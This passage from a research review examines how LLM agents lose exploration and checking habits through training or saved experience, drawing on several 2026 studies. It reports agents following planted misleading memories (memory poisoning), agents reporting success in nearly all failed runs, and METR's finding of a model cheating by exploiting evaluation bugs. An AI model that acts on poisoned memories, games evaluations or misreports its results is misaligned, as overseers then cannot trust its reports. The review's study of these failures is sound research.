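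UCB avoids this by choosing the option with the highest value of

average payoff + 0.5 × √(ln(choices so far) / times this option was chosen)

After 20 choices, UCB gives a score of 0.82 to an option that has averaged 0.6 over 15 tries, and 1.11 to one that has averaged 0.5 over only two tries, so it tries the second option again. Chen and colleagues rewarded some agents for matching UCB's choices, but the agents learned greedier versions that could abandon an option after a few poor payoffs. These agents earned more than UCB on average but occasionally failed badly.

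An agent could fit both sets of findings if it tried every button once and then gave up on the best one after a single unlucky payoff. It would have perfect coverage but would have stopped exploring too early.

### When training weakens the use of earlier information

An agent may also stop using information that it receives without having to ask. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, measures this by showing an agent different information early on, then putting it in the same situation and comparing its actions. The measure, d, adds up the differences in the probability of each action. If an agent goes left 90% of the time after one cue and 20% after another, and otherwise goes right,

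d = |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4

With two actions, d is twice the size of the difference that the context-sensitivity score measures. An agent that ignores the cue has a d of 0, and one that follows it perfectly has a d of 2.

Galozy's theorem concerns an agent that faces a common case and a rare one. It gives a condition under which the next small training step must reduce d:

share of rare cases < k / (k + L)

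Here k is how strongly reward from the common case pushes the agent towards ignoring the earlier information, and L is the maximum strength of the rare case's push in the other direction. If k is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10%. When rare cases make up 2% of the total, the push towards ignoring the information is at least 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80. At 20%, d might still fall, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

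The main assumption is that k is greater than zero, and the theorem does not show when this is true. This could happen when making the common action more likely after one cue also makes it more likely after the other. The result also covers only one small step from an agent whose behaviour still depends on the information, so it does not prove that d will keep falling.

Galozy's smallest test of the theorem has three stages. A small network with a memory sees a signal of 0 or 1, then has to respond to irrelevant signals for a while. Finally, it receives the same input whatever the first signal was, and must choose the action that matches that signal. Galozy trained the networks with both signals equally common until d was above 1.90, then continued training with one signal more common than the other. These are the averages over ten runs:

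| Share of the common signal in further training | Final d |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 |
| 80% | 1.91 |
| 90% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
| 98% | 1.37 |

At 98%, the networks still earned almost the maximum reward when the common signal dominated, but did worse when the other signal became the common one. Larger networks lost about as much of their dependence on the signal as smaller ones did. Galozy also directly measured how the reward pushed the networks and found that, on balance, it kept pushing them towards ignoring the signal, as the theorem requires.

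The networks trained at 60% also kept training after they had mastered the task, but they retained almost all of their sensitivity to the signal. Extra training alone therefore cannot explain the loss at 98%. The networks lost sensitivity when the extra training rarely included the case that required a different response.

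## Agents that carry experience from task to task

An agent can also develop habits after its developers release it, if it saves its past attempts or keeps training on them. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared these ways of learning in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and recorded how much each agent looked up.

The researchers took 109 tasks from four benchmarks. The agent fixed 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, and did 21 jobs in simulated apps, mostly moving and organising files. It also measured temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory (22 tasks) and repaired faulty queries to a financial database (44 tasks). The tasks in each environment arrived one at a time in random order, and the researchers ran each stream in five different orders.

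### Saved attempts, new weights or both

The first kind of agent starts each new task with a record in its context of what it did on earlier tasks, what the environment returned and whether it succeeded. The best version saved one successful attempt per task until its space was full.

The second kind trains on its own attempts with GRPO and keeps the changes to its weights for the rest of the stream.

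The third kind uses a version of self-distillation called SDPO. A copy of the model acts as a teacher. It receives a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the feedback on a failed one. Training then moves the agent's word probabilities towards the teacher's.

The agent makes 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers score them before it learns from them, to measure whether experience with earlier tasks helps with a new one. If they scored it after it learned, the agent could do well by repeating an answer that had just passed. The agent then learns from the attempts and practises the same task again, but the later attempts do not count.

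The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. "Saved attempts" means the best version described above.

| Agent | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Saved attempts | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Saved attempts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
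| Saved attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Saved attempts helped much more than either kind of training alone. A saved attempt can help with the next task, whereas GRPO made only eight small updates per task. In the database stream, which was twice as long as the others, GRPO did about as well as saved attempts. Longer streams might favour training, although the environments differ in other ways.

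Adding GRPO to the best saved attempts raised the mean by only 2.2 points, and success in the apps fell. The evidence for combining GRPO with saved attempts is stronger when the agent also saved failed attempts, because GRPO then raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved results in all 20 streams.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Agents with saved attempts searched less, much as people with strong travel habits looked up less about their journeys. These agents read less of xarray's code, surveyed the laboratory less often, and soon almost stopped reading the apps' documentation. Agents adapted only by training their weights stayed closer to the unadapted agent on all three measures.

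Most of this looks efficient. In one laboratory task, the agent with saved attempts looked around about twice per attempt and succeeded all 16 times. The GRPO agent looked around about five times per attempt and succeeded 5 times.

In the database stream, however, agents with saved attempts also increasingly submitted a query without first running one. One task asked agents to group loans into "Gold" and "Non-Gold" card types and count each group. The unadapted agent and the GRPO agent ran a query before submitting in all 16 attempts, the SDPO agent did so in 10, and the agent with saved attempts did so in none.

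Documentation explains how an app works, which stays the same from task to task, so an agent that remembers it gains little by reading it again. But running a query can show whether the answer to the present task is right, which the agent cannot learn from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that agents may sensibly learn to skip documentation they remember, then skip queries in the same way.

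But checking would not have helped with the loans. All four agents failed every attempt. In the attempts that the researchers describe, the grader required the "Non-Gold" row first, although the task had not specified an order. The agents that ran the query saw the correct counts, 16 and 154, but submitted the rows in the wrong order.

On a task in another stream, about counting items in certain orders, the agent that didn't query first did better. An agent with saved attempts and SDPO never ran a query first and passed 6 of 16 attempts, while one with saved attempts and GRPO always ran one first and passed 2.

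Across the whole database stream, saved attempts led to more wrong submissions as well as more correct ones, partly because fewer attempts ran out of turns before submitting anything. The increase in wrong submissions therefore does not measure how much harm the missing checks did.

### How GRPO brought the checks back

When the researchers added GRPO to saved attempts, the agents checked their work more but still made few lookups. They more often ran the same test before and after changing xarray's code, and more often inspected a substance while heating or cooling it. In the database stream, the share of attempts that included a query fell at first, as it did with saved attempts alone, then rose back towards the unadapted agent's level.

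In one task using the apps, the agent had to read an electricity bill of $119 and request equal shares from three roommates. The payer also owed a share, so the right amount was $119 / 4 = $29.75. In one attempt, the agent with saved attempts asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. With GRPO, it calculated the correct amount, read back all three requests and then submitted.

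In 16 tries, the agent with saved attempts succeeded 10 times and inspected the final result once. With GRPO training, it succeeded all 16 times and inspected the result 7 times. It succeeded the other 9 times without inspecting the result, so inspection cannot explain the whole improvement.

If attempts with a check earn more reward, GRPO makes checking more likely even when the saved examples encourage the agent to skip it. GRPO can also remove checks that lower the reward, but here a check lowered the reward only if the agent ran out of turns. The database tasks allowed only five turns, and adding GRPO there increased both unfinished and successful attempts.

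Self-distillation may lack this correction because the teacher has often seen a working answer. As an invented example, suppose the agent checks 80% of the time but the teacher checks only 30%. Training then moves the agent towards checking less, although it won't have the answer when it meets a new task. Mirtaheri and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation but did not test it.

The study's main limit is that the apps and the database worked the same way throughout each stream, so agents were often right to rely on earlier lookups. The study therefore shows that agents searched less, but not that they failed to adapt to change. It also covers only one model, and the researchers did not force agents to check or prevent them from checking, which would have shown how much the checks matter.

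A follow-up experiment reused saved attempts from one environment in another. Attempts from each of the other three environments raised success on xarray but lowered it in the apps. Old experience can therefore lower success when it does not fit the new task, although each result came from a single stream of experience.

### When a tool changes without notice

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the environment does change. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored an event's invitees in a field called "attendees", and the other called the field "guests".

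An agent first completed a task on one version. It then received a similar task, either on the same version or, without notice, on the other one. A third group of agents did only the second task. The services returned no error when an agent used the old form. The calendar accepted a request with the old field name, ignored that field and stored an event without guests.

The table gives average success for six models. In the first row, the documentation gave the range of a number, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. In the second, it gave everything the agent needed. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of change.

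| Documentation | No experience | Experience still valid | Experience out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experienced agents often failed both to look for new information and to use it. Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the fields. Experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Experienced agents whose tool description included the new field name still succeeded only 49% of the time.

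Failing to search is easier to justify than ignoring the field name. An agent that has just used a calendar successfully has little reason to expect it to have changed, so it may reasonably skip the documentation. But the field name is already in the agent's context, so reading it takes no extra step.

The failures also became more common as the number of earlier tasks grew. This is an effect of practice, but it differs from overtraining because the agents' weights never changed. Their experience was in their context or stored notes.

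Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation helped only if the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the stored result worked, but took more than twice as many calls to the model. Agents rarely noticed the problem without such a check. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

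Xu and colleagues also gave agents earlier tasks that the researchers had written. When these included a single check, most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared, because the agents copied the check along with the old call. An agent that saves its attempts might therefore do better if it keeps those that include a check. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test this, because they selected attempts by reward or success.

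The changes in these experiments were always silent. A service that rejected the old field would give the agent a reason to look again. The six models also did not include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Memories that give the wrong advice

An agent may also receive a memory that was never right for its task. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave such memories to agents that operate websites. In one task, the agent had to review a product. According to the misleading memory, the agent should start from its account page and avoid the product page because the review form there often failed to load. The agent actually needed to use the product page.

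On 77 tasks, five models took the first step of the wrong advice between 63% and 72% of the time, according to another language model that judged their actions. The success rates below cover only the tasks where the model followed the advice:

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38% | 31% |
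| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49% | 24% |

Chen and colleagues call this a compliance trap: the models follow bad advice about equally often, but the success rates of the more capable ones fall further. This is partly because those models start with higher success rates, and a model that succeeds 23% of the time cannot lose 25 points. But the two strongest models also lost a larger share of their successes, 40% and 52%, compared with 9% for the weakest. Only those two models' losses are clearly larger than chance would explain.

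The researchers had chosen the 77 tasks because memories changed the Qwen models' results on them, and this selection probably exaggerates the effect. They therefore built another 231 tasks without it. On these, wrong memories lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 22.5% to 1.3%, while memories about unrelated tasks made almost no difference.

In some of these tasks, the website showed the agent a correction with current information, but the agent's memory included an instruction to ignore it. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in about a quarter of these tasks without the memory. With it, they acted against the correction and succeeded in none.

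A warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the harm to Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points. But it also reduced the benefit of good memories by 11.0 points. If a share p of memories is wrong, the warning is worthwhile when

17.2 × p > 11.0 × (1 − p)

which means when more than 39% are wrong. The warning made the model trust all memories less, without making it much better at telling good ones from bad.

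Another approach is to try each task without memory first and use the memory only after a failure. With good memories, this worked at least as well as always using them. On the 77 tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 50.6% of the time with this approach, compared with 41.6% when the memory was always there. On the 231 tasks, the two methods were about equal. But the agent has to know that it has failed, and agents usually did not know this when they faced the silent changes in *Experience Rot*.

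These results are weaker evidence of habit than the calendar results. The researchers, or another language model, wrote the memories, so the agents had never practised the wrong response. Some memories also warned against the right response, and an agent that follows them may be relying too much on its instructions. This is almost the reverse of the problem with instruction tuning, where models relied too little on their context. Training models to rely more on context in general could therefore make the problem with memories worse.

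### Repeating a plan that partly works

Agents can also hold on to their own earlier strategies. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Players had five or ten attempts at each game to work out the rules. The agents could use experience from earlier attempts, but their weights stayed fixed.

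The researchers compared the actions in consecutive attempts:

similarity = 2 × matching actions / total actions in both attempts

If two attempts have 10 actions each and 6 of them match in order, the similarity is 12 / 20 = 0.6. The average similarity was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents built on Claude Opus 5. When an attempt scored worse than the one before, the next attempt set a new personal best 33% of the time for people and 22% of the time for agents.

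The people in this comparison were the three highest scorers in each game, out of 21 to 30 participants. Choosing players by their best score favours those who set new personal bests, and the researchers did not select the agents' runs this way. People also had only 39 such setbacks, so the difference between 33% and 22% could be chance. On a scale where 100 is roughly the best known result, the average participant's best score was 44, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 80, and the best human player in each game averaged 84.

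Repeating actions is not necessarily a mistake either, because the games in this comparison stayed the same from one attempt to the next. Records of individual runs show more clearly that some agents stopped looking too early. In a game about combining gems, one Opus 5 agent failed to combine two valuable gems and wrote a note never to try that level again. It then kept using a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. Another agent rewrote its own instructions after a single failed combination, ruling out many combinations it had never tried.

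Both agents turned one result into a general rule. Saving complete records instead of written lessons might make such a rule easier to correct, because the original evidence is still there. With the model Kimi K3, agents that kept complete records improved more over their attempts than agents that kept summaries, but with Opus 5, some of the summary-based methods did as well or better.

Li and colleagues also changed the characters, menus or layouts between attempts while keeping the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5 gained an average of 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed, but only 2.2 when these details did. Opus 5 slowed much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. In one game, the player serves dishes to a king from a menu that keeps changing. An agent built on GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its first five attempts, and the king accepted some of those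 dishes and refused others. An agent built on Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted, worked out that sourness made no difference, and then tested temperature and salt.

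## Software agents that see a solution and do not open it

Agents that save their past attempts look up less information, but an agent can also miss useful information on a task it has never seen before. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested this with a method they call solution injection. They put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, where its value should be obvious, and recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it opened it.

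The experiment used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs such as processing data or setting up a server. SWE-Bench Verified contains reported problems in real software for the agent to fix, and AppWorld contains everyday tasks in simulated apps. On the first two, the solution was in a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, the agent could get it with an extra command, listed on the help page as returning the complete solution to the current task.

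### How often agents saw and opened the solution

An attempt counts as a discovery if one of the agent's commands brings the solution's name or description into its context. It counts as an interaction if the agent uses the solution's name in a command, for example to read or run the file. Each agent made ten attempts at each task, from which the researchers calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts included an interaction:

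interaction@k = 1 − (groups of k attempts with no interaction) / (all groups of k attempts)

They averaged this over all tasks and calculated discovery@k in the same way.

Suppose an agent opens the solution in 3 of 10 attempts, so interaction@1 is 30%. The ten attempts form 45 pairs, and in 21 of them the agent opens the solution in neither attempt, so interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 53%. Interaction@10 is 100%. If the agent never opens the solution to a second task, the averages over both tasks are 15%, 27% and 50%.

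The table shows the percentage of single attempts in which each model saw the solution and the percentage in which it opened the solution. The researchers had fine-tuned Command A, a model from Cohere, on command-line tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw | Opened | SWE-Bench: saw | Opened | AppWorld: saw | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 98.2 | 17.4 | 97.5 | 0.5 |
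| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 50.3 | 93.9 | 14.8 | 90.8 | 6.3 |

The gap between seeing the solution command and using it was widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.54% of attempts and called the command in 0.53%. GLM-4.7 solved 62% of AppWorld tasks when it could get the solution with one command and 63% when it could not.

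Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, even under the best conditions. But in their Terminal-Bench tests, GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A opened about 63% of the solutions they saw.

The agents' instructions also affect how to interpret these figures. The AppWorld prompt told the agent to read the help page before doing anything else, so the high discovery rate there is weak evidence that agents search without being told to. The Terminal-Bench prompt told the agent to investigate every file it discovered, so an agent that did not open solution.sh was also disobeying an instruction. The SWE-Bench prompt listed the steps of a normal bug fix, which gave the agent less reason to open an unrelated file.

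Leaving the file closed is partly a failure to use information, because the agent already has the file's name, and partly a failure to search, because it has to open the file to learn more. The experiment does not fully measure context sensitivity. The researchers did not count how often agents opened equally prominent but useless files, so an agent that opened everything would have scored perfectly.

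### Reasoning, instructions and an extra tool

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution more often on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it opened 17.65% of the solutions it saw when reasoning was low, 36.68% when it was medium and 45.69% when it was high. On SWE-Bench, the share of all attempts in which it opened the solution rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, but on AppWorld it stayed near zero. By contrast, longer reasoning often led models back to the familiar answer in Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles. Extra reasoning may have been more useful here because the agents did not have to overcome a well-known solution.

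Instructions also affected how often the agent opened the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b opened the Terminal-Bench solution in 23.1% of attempts. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and also telling it to investigate every file raised it to 37.1%. With this last prompt, it also solved the most tasks on the original benchmark, where there was no solution to find (44.5%, compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt).

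Small differences in success rate can be misleading, however. Adding the solution to AppWorld raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 2.6 points, but the agent called the solution command in only about one attempt in 200, so most of that rise was probably chance. As printed, a prompt that asks the agent to reflect after each step also includes the instruction to investigate every file, yet the agent opened the solution in only 30.6% of attempts with this prompt. Either the printed prompt is wrong or the instruction has less effect than the comparison of prompts suggests.

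On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues found that giving agents a file-editing tool in addition to a command line made them open the solution less often. They used two scaffolds, the programs that prompt a model and carry out its commands. The Command A model in this comparison had been fine-tuned on software repairs.

| Model and scaffold | Opened after seeing: command line only | Opened after seeing: with editor | Solved: command line only | Solved: with editor |
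|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18% | 11% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18% | 9% | 12% | 49% |
| Command A, Terminus | 23% | 20% | 43% | 45% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 12% | 6% | 25% | 35% |

The editor clearly helps with the work itself, but it seems to lead agents straight to editing. Agents that did open the solution typically did so around step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it, so the editor apparently kept some agents from opening the file rather than just delaying them.

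The researchers did not include this editor when they fine-tuned Command A, and they suggest that the pattern comes from pre-training, when the model first learned to predict text. It could also come from Cohere's own later training, which may have included similar tools.

### Narrow and broad training data

To study the effect of training, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Command A on different tasks. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each training task five times and kept only the shortest successful attempt as an example. This probably removed much of the exploration that turned out to be unnecessary, so training on these examples may itself have made the models explore less.

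One set of examples covered a broad range of command-line tasks and the other only AppWorld. The researchers trained three models on each set and tested them all on both benchmarks. These are the average percentages:

| Test | Training data | Saw the solution | Opened it | Opened it after seeing it | Opened it at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Broad | 90.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 41.5 |
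| AppWorld | AppWorld only | 98.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 26.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Broad | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 | 92.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld only | 65.2 | 40.8 | 63 | 81.7 |

The paper's text gives 29.8% for the AppWorld-only models, but the three models scored 33.3%, 26.3% and 21.1%, which average 26.9%.

The models with narrow training opened fewer solutions on both benchmarks, but for different reasons, which a single interaction rate would not show. On Terminal-Bench, they saw the solution less often but were just as likely to open it when they did. On AppWorld, they saw it more often but were about half as likely to open it.

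These results compare models trained on different kinds of data but similar amounts, so they do not test overtraining. According to the paper's main text, each model trained on about 20,000 turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and action. But the appendix lists 14,005 turns for the broad data and 15,841 for AppWorld, each used twice.

Breadth of training is only one possible explanation. The AppWorld-only models had practised on the same apps used in the AppWorld test, and the help page had never offered a solution during that practice. They may have learned a routine for that page, such as finding the right app and logging in. But practice in the same kind of environment does not always have this effect. On SWE-Bench, the model fine-tuned on software repairs opened the solution in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 14.8% for the model with broad command-line training, though this comparison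 is based on one run.

Narrow training had another drawback, which resembles the sharpening Yue and colleagues found after RL. The AppWorld-only models solved more AppWorld tasks in a single attempt (44% compared with 35%), but fewer when given ten attempts (67% compared with 69%). The second difference is small, and the scores of individual models overlap.

Engländer and colleagues then tried three kinds of fine-tuning to make agents use what they found. They selected examples in which the agent began by exploring, they removed files partway through a task and later put them back, and they inserted disruptive steps that the agent had to recover from. None raised the interaction rate.

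They suspect that ordinary training examples teach agents to look only for what they expect, because the environment rarely contradicts an agent's plan when the agent is succeeding. The failed remedies don't test this directly. A more direct test might adapt the approach that worked in Baba Is You, where Xu and colleagues trained on pairs of identical maps with opposite rules. Each pair could be the same task with and without a helpful file, so the agent would have to notice the file to choose the right action.

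It is also unclear whether later training suppresses this kind of attention or models never develop it. The researchers could not measure it before that training, because a model that has only learned to predict text cannot work as an agent.

### Avoiding a trap, or a form of cheating

An agent might have a good reason not to open a file called solution.sh. It might suspect a trap, or think the file is an answer key that it should not use.

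Engländer and colleagues looked for such reasons in what the agents wrote. For each attempt in which a solution appeared but the agent never opened it, they used GLM-4.7 to classify the agent's reaction in its next three turns. They found no agent that suspected a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. In more than 96% of these attempts on SWE-Bench, the agent did not mention the solution. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in half of such attempts, usually without planning to open it.

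In one AppWorld example, the agent had to message some of its user's contacts. It listed the available apps, one of which was called "solution", and then opened the help page for the phone app.

This is good evidence that the agents weren't avoiding the file because they suspected a trap, but weaker evidence that they weren't worried about cheating. None of the five categories covered agents that considered the file off limits, and an agent can avoid something without writing down why. GLM-4.7 also judged its own attempts, although the researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct. Every prompt also told the agent to complete the task "all by yourself", which was about not asking the user for help, but an agent could have taken it more broadly.

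The file's name made little difference to how often agents opened it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 37.1% of attempts when it was named solution.sh and 37.5% when it was named README.md, the usual name for a file that introduces a project. Concern about cheating would not explain why an agent ignores a README. On SWE-Bench, even putting an instruction to read the file first in its name did not help.

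The researchers also tested whether gpt-oss-120b could use a solution once it had one:

| What the agent received on Terminal-Bench | Opened the file | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| The file, as before | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| The file, and a request to reflect when it first appeared | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The solution in its first reasoning step, without a file | | 61.7% |
| The solution in the task prompt, without a file | | 76.3% |
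| The file, and an instruction to run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The request to reflect is the most informative of these changes. The agent opened the file much more often when asked only whether anything it had observed could be relevant, even though the request did not give it permission to use the file. This suggests that it had often failed to consider the file. The instruction to run the file is less informative because it both drew attention to the file and made clear that the agent could use it.

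These trials also show that not opening the file was only part of the problem. The agent still failed 38% of tasks when its first reasoning step contained the complete solution, compared with 55.5% when it had no solution. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents can use such information, but the results suggest they often use it badly.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents using scientific software, where cheating was not an issue. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running a simulator of chemical reactions in water, whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. They either received the report in their context or saw a table of contents and opened the parts they wanted. They computed the correct value about as often in both cases, but gave it as their answer less often when they had to open the report themselves.

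Not all recent agents overlook unexpected opportunities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task forbids.

GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably trained extensively, though OpenAI does not say how much, so heavy training evidently does not prevent an agent from finding and exploiting something its evaluators did not expect. This does not show that the model notices helpful information in general, because a count of cheating attempts leaves out the opportunities it missed. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the rate of cheating.

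RL might teach agents to open the injected solutions. At gpt-oss-120b's rate on AppWorld, about 8% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one call to the solution command. If that attempt succeeded while others failed, GRPO would make the call more likely. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test this.

### Finishing a task without learning the surroundings

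An agent can also complete its task while learning little about its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a method called Task2Quiz. Agents first carried out tasks in text games, moving between rooms, opening containers and unlocking doors. They then answered questions about the game world, such as where an object was or which key fitted a lock. The benchmark has 30 game worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

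The table gives the results for agents that kept their full history in context. A hidden property is something the agent can discover only by acting, such as whether a box is locked.

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Locations | Hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 68% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 63% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 63% | 44% |

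GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but answered the fewest questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B did the reverse, so task success was a poor guide to what an agent knew. The three open models completed fewer tasks with each of three memory systems than with their full history, perhaps because the systems discarded details that mattered later.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to too little exploration, since agents learn to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. But their scoring makes this hard to establish. The benchmark marks a question as unanswerable for an agent that never did anything that could have revealed the answer. If an agent never touched a box, the correct response to a question about its lock is that it doesn't know. Low scores on hidden properties may therefore partly reflect agents guessing instead of recognising that they don't know. Qwen3-32B may have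 scored well partly because it completed few tasks, which left more questions unanswerable.

### Whether the agents lack curiosity

Engländer and colleagues say that agents that leave the solutions unopened lack environmental curiosity, which they define as recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for curiosity and argue that current language-model agents do not meet it. In their view, these agents explore by varying their actions at random, while the function that turns context into predictions stays the same.

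They propose four conditions for curiosity. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and it must improve those predictions using what it observes during the task. It must choose actions partly for what it expects to learn from them. It must still be able to use what it learned after the observations have left its context. An agent doing open-ended research must also choose its own questions.

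For example, an agent studying a new material might have two hypotheses about it. If both predict that the material will melt at 200°C, heating it to that temperature won't show which is right. A curious agent would look for an experiment where the hypotheses predict different results, whereas an agent that explores at random might run either kind of experiment.

One objection is that in-context learning already improves a model's predictions as it observes more. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two conditions but argue that it fails the other two, because the agent still acts to complete its task and loses the improvement when its context runs out. Another objection is that RL changes the weights, but they reply that standard RL does so between tasks, too late to affect what the agent investigates during the current one.

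The paper cites the injected solutions as evidence that agents with tools do not measurably improve their predictions, but that experiment measured whether agents opened a file and did not test any predictions. An agent could learn a lot about its environment and still leave the file closed. The paper's own standard of proof also supports a weaker conclusion than its headline claim. When a system's workings are hidden inside a network, the paper says only that nobody has demonstrated the system's curiosity.

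They suggest testing such systems by offering an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the one that would teach it more. Solution injection does not do this, because opening the file both gives the agent information and helps with its task.

Even an agent that meets all four conditions may not investigate something new. The original agent in Kauvar's empty arena arguably met them, since it had a world model and a reward for reaching uncertain situations, but it was still slow to approach a ball that appeared later.
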